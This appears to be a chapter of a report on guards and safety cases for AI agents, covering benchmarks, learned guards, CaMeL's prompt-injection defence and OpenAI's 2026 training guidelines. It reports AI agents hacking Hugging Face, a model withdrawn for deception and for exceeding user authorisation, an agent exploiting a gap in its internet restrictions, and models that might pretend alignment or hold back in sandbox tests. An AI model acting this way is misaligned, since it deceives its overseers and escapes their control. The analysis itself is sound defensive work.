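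If the guard enforces the same rules that the experimenter uses to count violations, a correct guard will always produce zero violations, so that result is unsurprising. The 80.1% figure is more informative because it shows that the rules left the agents room to work. Whether the other fifth of episodes matter depends on the job, since a shopping agent that gives up does little harm, but an agent that gives up on arranging pain relief might do more.

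For an agent that answers questions, giving up is a good safe state, provided that the agent says it has given up. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) tested this on questions that take four linked look-ups in a set of paragraphs. Ordinary code checks each result, for example that it isn't empty and that a "who" question is answered with a person or organisation. After a fixed number of rejections, the agent stops and reports which check it failed.

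The pilot consisted of 47 runs on five questions, using one small model with 8 billion weights. Without the checks, the agent answered none of the questions. It used up its 12 steps or, when Afoud and Wu removed that limit, called the same tool until the provider cut it off. With the checks, it answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined in the other two. The second pass through the questions exactly repeated the first, so this amounts to four questions out of five. Afoud and Wu point out that the improved version refused to repeat an identical action. That refusal could have ended the loops by itself, so the pilot can't show that the checks ended them.

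The pilot was designed to count silent errors, which are wrong answers delivered as if they were right. None occurred in any version, because the small model broke down before it could produce one. Silent errors appeared in informal runs with larger models, and the rule-based checks repeatedly missed some of them.

One run of the small model shows how a mistake gets past such checks. The question asked for the son of an Italian navigator who had explored a certain coast for England. The agent split the question into four parts and picked the wrong navigator in the second, which led to another wrong name in the third. Each intermediate answer was of the right type and appeared in one of the paragraphs, so it passed every check. As with the false airspeed of 250 knots, the error could not be detected from the value alone.

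### Judging industrial advice by the action it proposes

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to evaluate the advice that language models give to chemical plant operators. It judges the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, because a model might correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a reactor and then recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow reading, exceeds its authority or comes too late.

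Software checks whether the record of the action is complete, the evidence is valid, the advice addresses the hazard, the action is permitted, and its predicted consequences are acceptable. An action that fails any of these checks gets no score. Without this rule, a forbidden action could still score well. ADMITBench gives permission 20% of the total weight, so a simple weighted average would give 0.80 to an action that broke the plant's procedures but was otherwise perfect.

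Two other rules are worth copying in a guard. The first is that recommending that operators wait, verify a reading or call a supervisor can be the correct answer when the evidence is poor. The second is that the plant's engineers, not the model, decide how far ahead to check the consequences, so a model can't get a slow-acting hazard approved by considering only the first few minutes.

ADMITBench is an offline test and doesn't intervene in a running plant. Its first release covers one reactor and one distillation column, both described by the same project. Misra and colleagues haven't yet reported results for any model. They warn that an incomplete procedure or a wrong safety limit in the plant's description will produce misleading verdicts.

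### A learned guard with a learned fallback

Refusing a command doesn't help when a car is already heading towards an obstacle, so Pandya, Bland and colleagues train a guard called ReGuard that replaces an unsafe action with a safer one (*From Refusal to Recovery*).

The designers first define a margin, a number that falls below zero when the harm occurs. For the car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a state is then the worst margin the system will ever reach from there if it does its best to stay safe:

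V(state) = max over strategies of (min over future times of the margin).

The states with a value of zero or more form the recoverable set. ReGuard is a language model with about a billion weights that learns, by trial and error in a simulator, to estimate this value for each possible action. If the agent proposes an action with a negative estimate, ReGuard replaces it with the one with the highest estimate.

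One simulated shopping cart shows what the value adds. The user had a budget of $50, the cart held seven items costing $469.89, and the agent could remove five before checkout. An unguarded agent first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Its two remaining removals could no longer bring the cart within budget, because the cheapest two items left cost $34.00 and $16.99, which is 99 cents too much. The unguarded agent finished at $118.98, while ReGuard finished the same cart at $40.94.

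ReGuard stayed within budget on seven of eight carts. Three small unguarded models each did so on four or five, and GPT-4o did so on seven without any safety training. Eight carts are too few to show much more than that the method works. A short program could also have made the decision exactly, by adding up the prices of the cheapest items that could be left after the remaining removals.

In the harder driving test, the agent must steer a simulated car past obstacles, knowing its surroundings only from a written description. When ReGuard drove the whole way, it crashed or left the road in 18.8% of runs. A version that received exact positions instead of text failed in 13.2%, so failure may have been unavoidable from some starting positions. GPT-4o failed in 68.2% of runs and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, in 59.4%, though newer models may do better.

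Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard only as a guard for three other language models, without retraining it for each one, and it raised the success rate of all three. They compared it with a guard trained to recognise whether the *next* action would cause a crash. Giving that guard a capable fallback hardly helped, because it intervened after recovery had become impossible. As in Simplex, the guard's decision to intervene has to account for what its fallback can do.

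ReGuard resembles Simplex, but nobody has verified its decision module or its fallback, and one network supplies both. If the network overrates a dangerous action, it may approve that action when the agent proposes it, and may also choose it as the replacement when it rejects another action.

The tests found such errors. ReGuard flagged only 56% of the actions after which its own fallback failed, and judged the rest recoverable. Its estimate of the recoverable set is therefore too large, which is dangerous because it lets through actions that the fallback fails to recover from. The designer of an ordinary Simplex system would shrink the set until the proof held, but ReGuard has no proof. The evidence for its safety is a failure rate of 18.8%, measured in one simulator, which is far above any rate the standards accept.

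In a further experiment, the fallback was advice to a driver simulated by another language model. ReGuard was given the correct manoeuvre and had only to persuade the driver to make it. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%, and from 67.8% to 57.1% when the simulated driver responded only to urgent warnings. A safety case that relied on such advice would need evidence about real drivers.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

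ReGuard corrects an agent's mistakes, but an attacker can also make an agent misbehave. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a defense that uses a kind of partitioning to separate information instead of memory.

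Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in his last email. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the document's name, fetches the document, and sends it to Bob. A separate model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the name. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks each action against rules before carrying it out.

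In CaMeL, the model that writes the steps never reads the email, so an instruction in it such as "also delete the shared folder" has no effect. But the email can still determine the values that pass between steps. An attacker posing as Bob could ask for the payroll file, and the program would fetch it. To keep the file from reaching the attacker, CaMeL needs a rule, such as one that forbids the agent to send a file chosen by untrusted text to anyone who can't already open it. Somebody has to write such rules for each tool.

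With this protection, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. That is a modest loss for a guarantee that doesn't depend on either model resisting the attack. The loss would be larger on open-ended work. A request such as "Do whatever my landlord's email asks" can't become a fixed program before the system reads the email, and an agent sorting out a late project chooses most of its steps from what it has just read.

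The guarantee also covers only text written by outsiders. If the planning model misunderstands the user and writes a harmful program, the software will run it unless a rule forbids one of the steps.

### Language models that check other models

When nobody can write a rule, developers often use another language model as the guard. The guard is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agent.

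VReAct used the same model as judge and agent. The judge rejected all five plans it saw, typically because the plan didn't guarantee that a look-up would return the right person, which no plan could. Its most useful catch was an answer that consisted of a placeholder instead of a name. Afoud and Wu then wrote a rule for that case in three lines of code. They suggest running a judge during development and turning each recurring catch into a rule, which seems a good use for an unreliable guard.

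Using a different model helps only to the extent that its errors differ, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for separately written programs. Suppose that two guards each miss 5% of unsafe actions, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss the same action is

0.05² + ρ × 0.05 × 0.95.

If ρ is zero, this is 0.25%, or one unsafe action in 400. If ρ is 0.3, it is about 1.7%, nearly seven times as high.

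Language models share training text and find many of the same inputs difficult, so their errors are probably positively correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested more than 350 models for *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

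These measurements make it unsafe to assume that ρ is zero. They come mostly from questions with known answers, though, so they don't give ρ for a guard that approves or rejects actions.

### A panel of models for cloud computing

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, try to limit this correlation by design. Their example is an agent that has to free disk space and finds a backup folder called "active". It takes the name to mean that the backups are unfinished and proposes deleting them, but they are the only copies from which the database could be restored. Ordinary access controls allow the command because it is correctly written and the agent has permission to run it.

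In He and Yu's system, the agent submits the proposed change with its evidence. Software then selects a panel of two, four or seven language models, depending on the risk. The panel must include different models and roles, such as security auditor and database administrator, and some roles can veto a change. Each member votes after reading the proposal and a snapshot of the system. A separate program executes the change only after verifying the votes.

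He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 synthetic scenarios. When one agent reviewed its own proposals, it approved 18.5% of the unsafe ones, while the panel approved 0.3%. The median checking time ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk.

The improvement is large, but the 0.3% is much less certain than it looks. He and Yu ran each of the final test's 120 unsafe scenarios five times, so 0.3% is about two runs out of 600, and runs of the same scenario aren't independent. Even if the panel had handled all 120 scenarios correctly, the true failure rate on new scenarios of the same kind could be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence.

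Their evidence for diversity is also weak. They used four classes of model, so a panel of seven must repeat at least one class. They estimated correlations on a separate set with only 30 unsafe scenarios. A model that misses 5% of hazards would miss one or two of those, which is too few to tell whether two models miss the same ones. All the panel members also read the evidence the agent assembled, so misleading text in a log file could sway several at once.

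A more basic problem is how He and Yu labelled the scenarios. Fixed software rules decided whether each change was safe, based on the proposed change and the state of the system, and two people then checked the labels. A guard that applied the same rules to the same information would have made almost no mistakes. He and Yu did compare the panel with a rule-based guard, but that guard saw only the request, not the evidence behind it. Their experiment therefore tests the panel on cases that ordinary software could have decided, although the purpose of a panel is to decide cases that software can't.

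### Multiplying the guarantees of three layers

No single guard covers everything, so several researchers propose using layers of them. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that an agent needs at least three stages of checking, because the information for each becomes available at a different time.

In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms and bring water to anyone who needs it. Before the robot observes anything, the user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies, such as not entering during rest hours. The operational layer then checks whether the robot is certified to act in the current conditions, and may detect that a room is closed for a medical procedure. While the robot moves, the functional layer limits its force and its distance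 from people.

The layers aren't backups for one another. Each covers a different kind of harm, so the robot is safe only if all three do their job. Bensalem and colleagues calculate the probability as

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given O and U),

where U, O and F mean that the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees. This is the chain rule of probability, so it holds whether or not the failures are independent. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the result is 0.857. About one plan in seven would go wrong, and the chance of getting through ten separate plans safely would be about 21%.

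Trustworthy numbers to multiply are hard to find, and even the paper's own example uses inconsistent ones. Another of its formulas, also exact, gives 0.826 for the same robot, because the two formulas' inputs can't all be true. The second formula assumes that any two layers fail together in 2% of plans. The first assumes that the operational layer succeeds 94% of the time when the user layer succeeds, but the operational layer's overall success rate is only 90%. For both figures to hold, it must fail in 86% of the cases where the user layer fails, so the two fail together in 4.3% of plans.

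A third formula, which Bensalem and colleagues present as a lower limit, gives 0.830, which exceeds the exact answer of 0.826. It overcounts the overlaps between failures, and a valid lower limit from the same inputs is 0.81. These errors are easy to correct, but it is harder to correct a probability that changes with the people using the system. Bensalem and colleagues cite tests in which leading models failed to detect 12% of requests outside their permitted domain, and 71% when the requests were reworded adversarially. They assume that a purpose-built check would do better. If it did no better against an attacker, the 0.857 would fall to about a quarter.

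The paper acknowledges other problems with measuring the probabilities. An agent's steps depend on each other, one language model may serve several layers, and any change of model requires new measurements. The paper calls the formulas a target for certification and doesn't claim that anyone can use them to certify a system yet.

The argument for three stages also holds only if the user layer can judge a plan before the agent has observed anything. That is reasonable for a rule like "don't enter during rest hours", but it fails for the calendar agent in the previous section, whose plan looked harmless until the agent read that the appointment was medical. For agents that work with information, whether an action is permitted often depends on what they learn along the way, so one check at the start isn't enough.

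### Who wrote the rules

Where these systems did well, people had already decided what counted as unsafe and written it in a form that software could evaluate. This is true even of the learned guard. Pandya and colleagues didn't tell ReGuard which actions were dangerous, but they defined the margins, and their simulator calculated the outcomes. He and Yu's panel had no complete list of rules, but the answers it had to match came from rules.

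The tasks were also narrow. ReGuard's driving agent chose among steering left, steering right and going straight, and its shopping agent worked on one cart. The scenarios in He and Yu's study came from a dozen kinds of routine change, such as adding capacity or editing access rights.

Written rules can still miss the hazard they are meant to prevent. In He and Yu's sample proposal for pruning old backup files, the condition "active-restores-exist" only counts storage volumes, so it would still hold if an agent deleted every file on the backup volume.

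Grosvenor and colleagues divide authority more strictly in GURU, their system for automating engineering and operations. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and a validated physical model makes the final decision. A language model only translates people's requests and helps them review the evidence. In one test on unfamiliar aircraft shapes, GURU's workflow raised the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable solution from under 1% to 74% of 100 cases. These are the developers' own results, and they measure the whole workflow rather than its guard. But the division of authority is sound, because airflow calculations can be checked against equations.

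No such equations describe the effects of an email that accepts a contract. This makes it hard even to test a guard on the agent that has to sort out a late project, because testers need to label the agent's actions as safe or unsafe, and a program that could do so reliably could itself serve as the guard.

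## How much a safety case may rely on the model's own training

When nobody can write a program that recognises a harmful action, engineers need other evidence that an agent is safe. The obvious source is the model itself, since its developers trained it to behave well, tested it, and can inspect its internal activity. Safety engineers and AI developers disagree about how much of this evidence should count.

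The disagreement became practical when people started asking for safety cases for "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still describe the debate as nascent. Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, but said a safety case would ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe. Each position is best judged by the evidence it could provide for such a bound.

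### The dependability position

Bloomfield and Rushby, who call their position the dependability perspective, conclude that engineers should rely on the parts around a learned component rather than on the component itself. Testing alone can't justify a very low failure rate, so engineers also need to understand why a component works, and nobody understands a learned component that well.

This rules out *fault avoidance* (removing faults before a system goes into use) as the main strategy for AI, although flight control software relies mainly on it. Bloomfield and Rushby rely instead on *fault tolerance*, in which guards and diverse backups catch errors before they do harm, and on *resilience*, in which people recover from the failures that get through. In 2025 they called it an intractable problem to "align" opaque models (roughly, to make them act as people intend). They urged developers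 to engineer "systems that Use AI Safely" instead of pursuing safe AI.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) criticized the AI company and government safety frameworks they examined for relying on weak tests and on adjusting the model, which they compared to a fox guarding the henhouse.

How much force the argument has depends on how low the failure rate needs to be. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a rough scale, which they call speculative. The last column here applies the usual testing arithmetic, at 95% confidence:

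| Assurance | Failure rate | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Modest | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| Strong | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| Exceptional | 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion |

A developer can support a weak claim by testing a model on 3,000 representative tasks, without understanding how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest exceptional assurance for risks to human existence. A million agents each finishing a task every hour would take more than 340 years to complete the trials needed for that level of assurance. Understanding the design is therefore decisive for catastrophic harms and matters much less for an agent whose worst mistake would be minor.

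### What its defenders concede

Fault tolerance works only if somebody has defined the safety requirements well enough to recognise an error. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this is hard for a general-purpose model doing whatever a person does at a computer, because correctness in such work is difficult to specify or check. They sum up the usual standard as "I know it when I see it". They also expect that checking such a model will probably require more AI, since AI performs the function being checked.

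They propose layering the guards, as in their designs for cars, with conventional software at the bottom. They want AI checkers to be demonstrably more reliable than the systems those checkers monitor. But demonstrating that means counting a trained model's own test results as evidence of its reliability, which they are reluctant to do for the agent.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum that runs from a pure dependability argument, which gives no credit to learned components, to what they call the trustworthiness perspective, which claims full credit for them.

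Suppose an agent may do serious harm in at most one task in a million. If the engineers give the agent no credit, they have to assume that every proposal could be harmful, so the guard may miss at most one harmful proposal in a million. If they give it partial credit because tests show that it proposes harm in at most one task in 1,000, the guard may miss one harmful proposal in 1,000. Each one-in-1,000 claim then needs only about 3,000 failure-free trials.

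Testing the guard separately saves less testing than it appears to, because the trials have to be harmful proposals of the kind this agent really makes. An agent that makes one such proposal in 1,000 tasks needs three million tasks to produce 3,000 of them, as many as testing the whole system directly would take. Testers can provoke harmful proposals to save time, but then the safety case depends on the provoked ones resembling the natural ones.

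Long (2026), a doctoral student among the University of York's safety assurance researchers, argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that it isn't clear how to use dependability methods on advanced AI, or whether they work, because anyone who tries runs into unsolved scientific problems. For example, assurance starts by drawing a boundary around the system, and it is hard to say where that boundary lies for an agent that writes and runs its own programs.

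### Giving the model credit

The argument for trusting the model is strongest for open-ended work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company depends most on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and monitoring during training, when alignment is less certain. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as models gain broader access. For example, a sandbox that stopped the agent with the late project from emailing suppliers would also stop it from doing the job. If the agent needs that access and no rule can separate a good email from a ruinous one, safety has to depend partly on how the model tends to behave.

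*Safety Cases*, an online summary of the subject, describes an argument from incentives that uses the training process as evidence. The argument is that training rewarded the intended behaviour, so the model pursues the intended goal. It fails if the model learned a different goal that earned the same reward, or if the model behaves differently in situations unlike its training.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, explains why the second possibility is so awkward. He wants an AI to behave well on "dangerous inputs", situations in which it could successfully go rogue. His first step is to make sure it follows instructions on safe inputs, which developers can test. But the most important claim is about the dangerous inputs, which developers deliberately leave out of their tests because nobody can try them to see what happens.

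Joshua Clymer also points out in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* that a model may have problems too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in use. If an agent does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks, an evaluation of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of finding nothing, but ten million tasks in service would produce about 100 incidents.

Good evidence about training could still let developers conclude more from a test record. Conservative Bayesian inference can't help with the claim that a trained network makes no mistakes, but it could help with a narrower claim that might be true, such as "this model never tries to disable its monitor". If developers were justified in being 80% confident of that claim, then after any number of tasks without an attempt, there would be at least an 85% chance that the model would complete ten times that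 many further tasks without one.

That is useful credit, though far from one in a billion. It also assumes that the model behaves in service as it did in testing, and there is no agreed way to derive a figure like 80% from training records.

Inspecting a model's internals might eventually provide stronger evidence. *Safety Cases* describes the hope that developers could analyse a finished model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs. Present uses are more modest. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that examine the internal activity of OpenAI's models at every token, or fragment of text, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The whole monitoring system increases the computing needed for the work it monitors by an estimated 20%. OpenAI can do this without understanding how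 its models work. The classifiers are learned guards that read a model's internal state as well as its actions, so a safety case should credit them as it would any other guard, for the share of harmful behaviour they catch.

### OpenAI's training guidelines

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

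OpenAI's guidelines combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. They cover training but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting loopholes in their tasks, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further work. They should also attack their own sandboxes with saved copies of the models in training, and use live monitoring that can pause a run before it does harm.

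Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI says that the automated graders used in training should not see this reasoning. If they did, training could teach a model to hide its intentions, and a fault in alignment training would also disable the monitor. Engineers design redundant channels with a similar aim, so that one fault does not disable both.

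So far, evidence about the model has been most convincing as a reason to stop. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, partly to "establish more evidence of alignment". In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the company's explanation that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. One failed test is enough to refute a claim of safety, but passing tests supports only a weak bound on the failure rate. The regression also suggests that a good service record for one model is weak evidence that the next will be safe, even when the two are closely related.

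Mowshowitz doubts that following every guideline would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it. Counting attempts seems right for statistical reasons too. They are more common than successes, and developers would learn from them how often the agent proposes harm, a rate used in the earlier calculation.

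### Guaranteed-safe AI

A third group of researchers wants to replace statistical evidence with proof. Their proposal, guaranteed-safe AI, has three components: a *world model* of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a formal *safety specification* of which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that checks the AI against both. They want a quantitative guarantee, such as a proven limit on the probability of harm. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a programme on it called Safeguarded AI.

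For the refund agent, the world model could be little more than the payment ledger, and the specification could be that refunds never exceed payments. The verifier could check each proposal as the agent makes it, which is almost the same as the guard that Bloomfield and Rushby would recommend. For the agent with the late project, the world model would have to include which colleagues still need a folder and whether the manager has agreed to a price.

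Bloomfield and Rushby see the proposal as an exception to the fox-and-henhouse problem, but they object that it covers only three of the eight steps in engineering a critical system: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements and verifying the implementation. It doesn't explicitly cover hazard analysis, checking that the requirements deal with all the hazards, or the overall safety case, which they consider the hardest and most failure-prone steps. They say that no modern aircraft accident has come from faulty verification, and they trace the failures to requirements, as with MCAS.

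The objection also limits the harm rate that a proof can justify. Suppose a proof shows that harm occurs less than once in a billion tasks if the world model is right, and the engineers are 99% sure that the model leaves out nothing important. A stronger proof would not reduce the remaining 1% doubt.

Guaranteed-safe AI is still a research programme. Bloomfield and Rushby again called such proposals speculative in June 2025. A language model is vastly larger than the ACAS Xu networks, and there is no table of correct outputs, such as emails, to compare it with.

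### When safeguards share a weakness

Because no technique is reliable enough alone, AI developers combine several, a strategy called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten techniques that each have a one in ten chance of failing. In the optimistic case, where their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in 10 billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, it stays at one in ten.

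As with the nuclear protection systems, even a small overlap in failures removes most of the benefit of combining techniques. If some shared condition defeats all ten techniques in one case out of 100, the probability that all ten fail is at least one in 100.

Dung and Mai look for shared conditions by judging seven alignment techniques against seven ways they could fail. Three of the techniques are cheap enough to fit easily into current training. In the first, people rate a model's answers. In the second, another model rates them against written principles. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai find that five conditions threaten all three:

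- The model's abilities increase very far or very suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
- Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly.
- Checking its work is no easier than doing the work.
- It generalises from its training in a dangerous way.

Other techniques share fewer failure modes. In *debate*, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that is only pretending. *Representation engineering* finds and changes the internal patterns associated with concepts such as honesty, and doesn't depend on anyone checking the model's work. Dung and Mai judge that only dangerous generalisation threatens both, but they know of no highly capable general-purpose model trained with debate.

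These are judgements rather than measurements. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it isn't entirely consistent. Their summary table lists a technique called iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The analysis is good evidence that an assessor shouldn't multiply the failure probabilities of similar training methods, but it can't supply the correct combined probability.

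Dung and Mai leave monitoring and evaluation out of the comparison but consider them promising additions because they differ so much from training. By that reasoning, OpenAI gains more from adding containment and monitoring to its alignment training than it would from adding another way of rating answers.

Even these layers can share a weakness. OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape or reach the live internet. If those models were only pretending to be aligned, they might hold back, and the sandbox would look stronger than it is. The same deception would undermine both the alignment training and the evidence for containment. Testing with human attackers or another developer's models would make that evidence more independent.

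OpenAI also cuts its research clusters off from the internet, a conventional measure that can be designed without assuming anything about the model's motives. It still has to be free of gaps. In September 2026, the company paused training of its most capable models after an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot.
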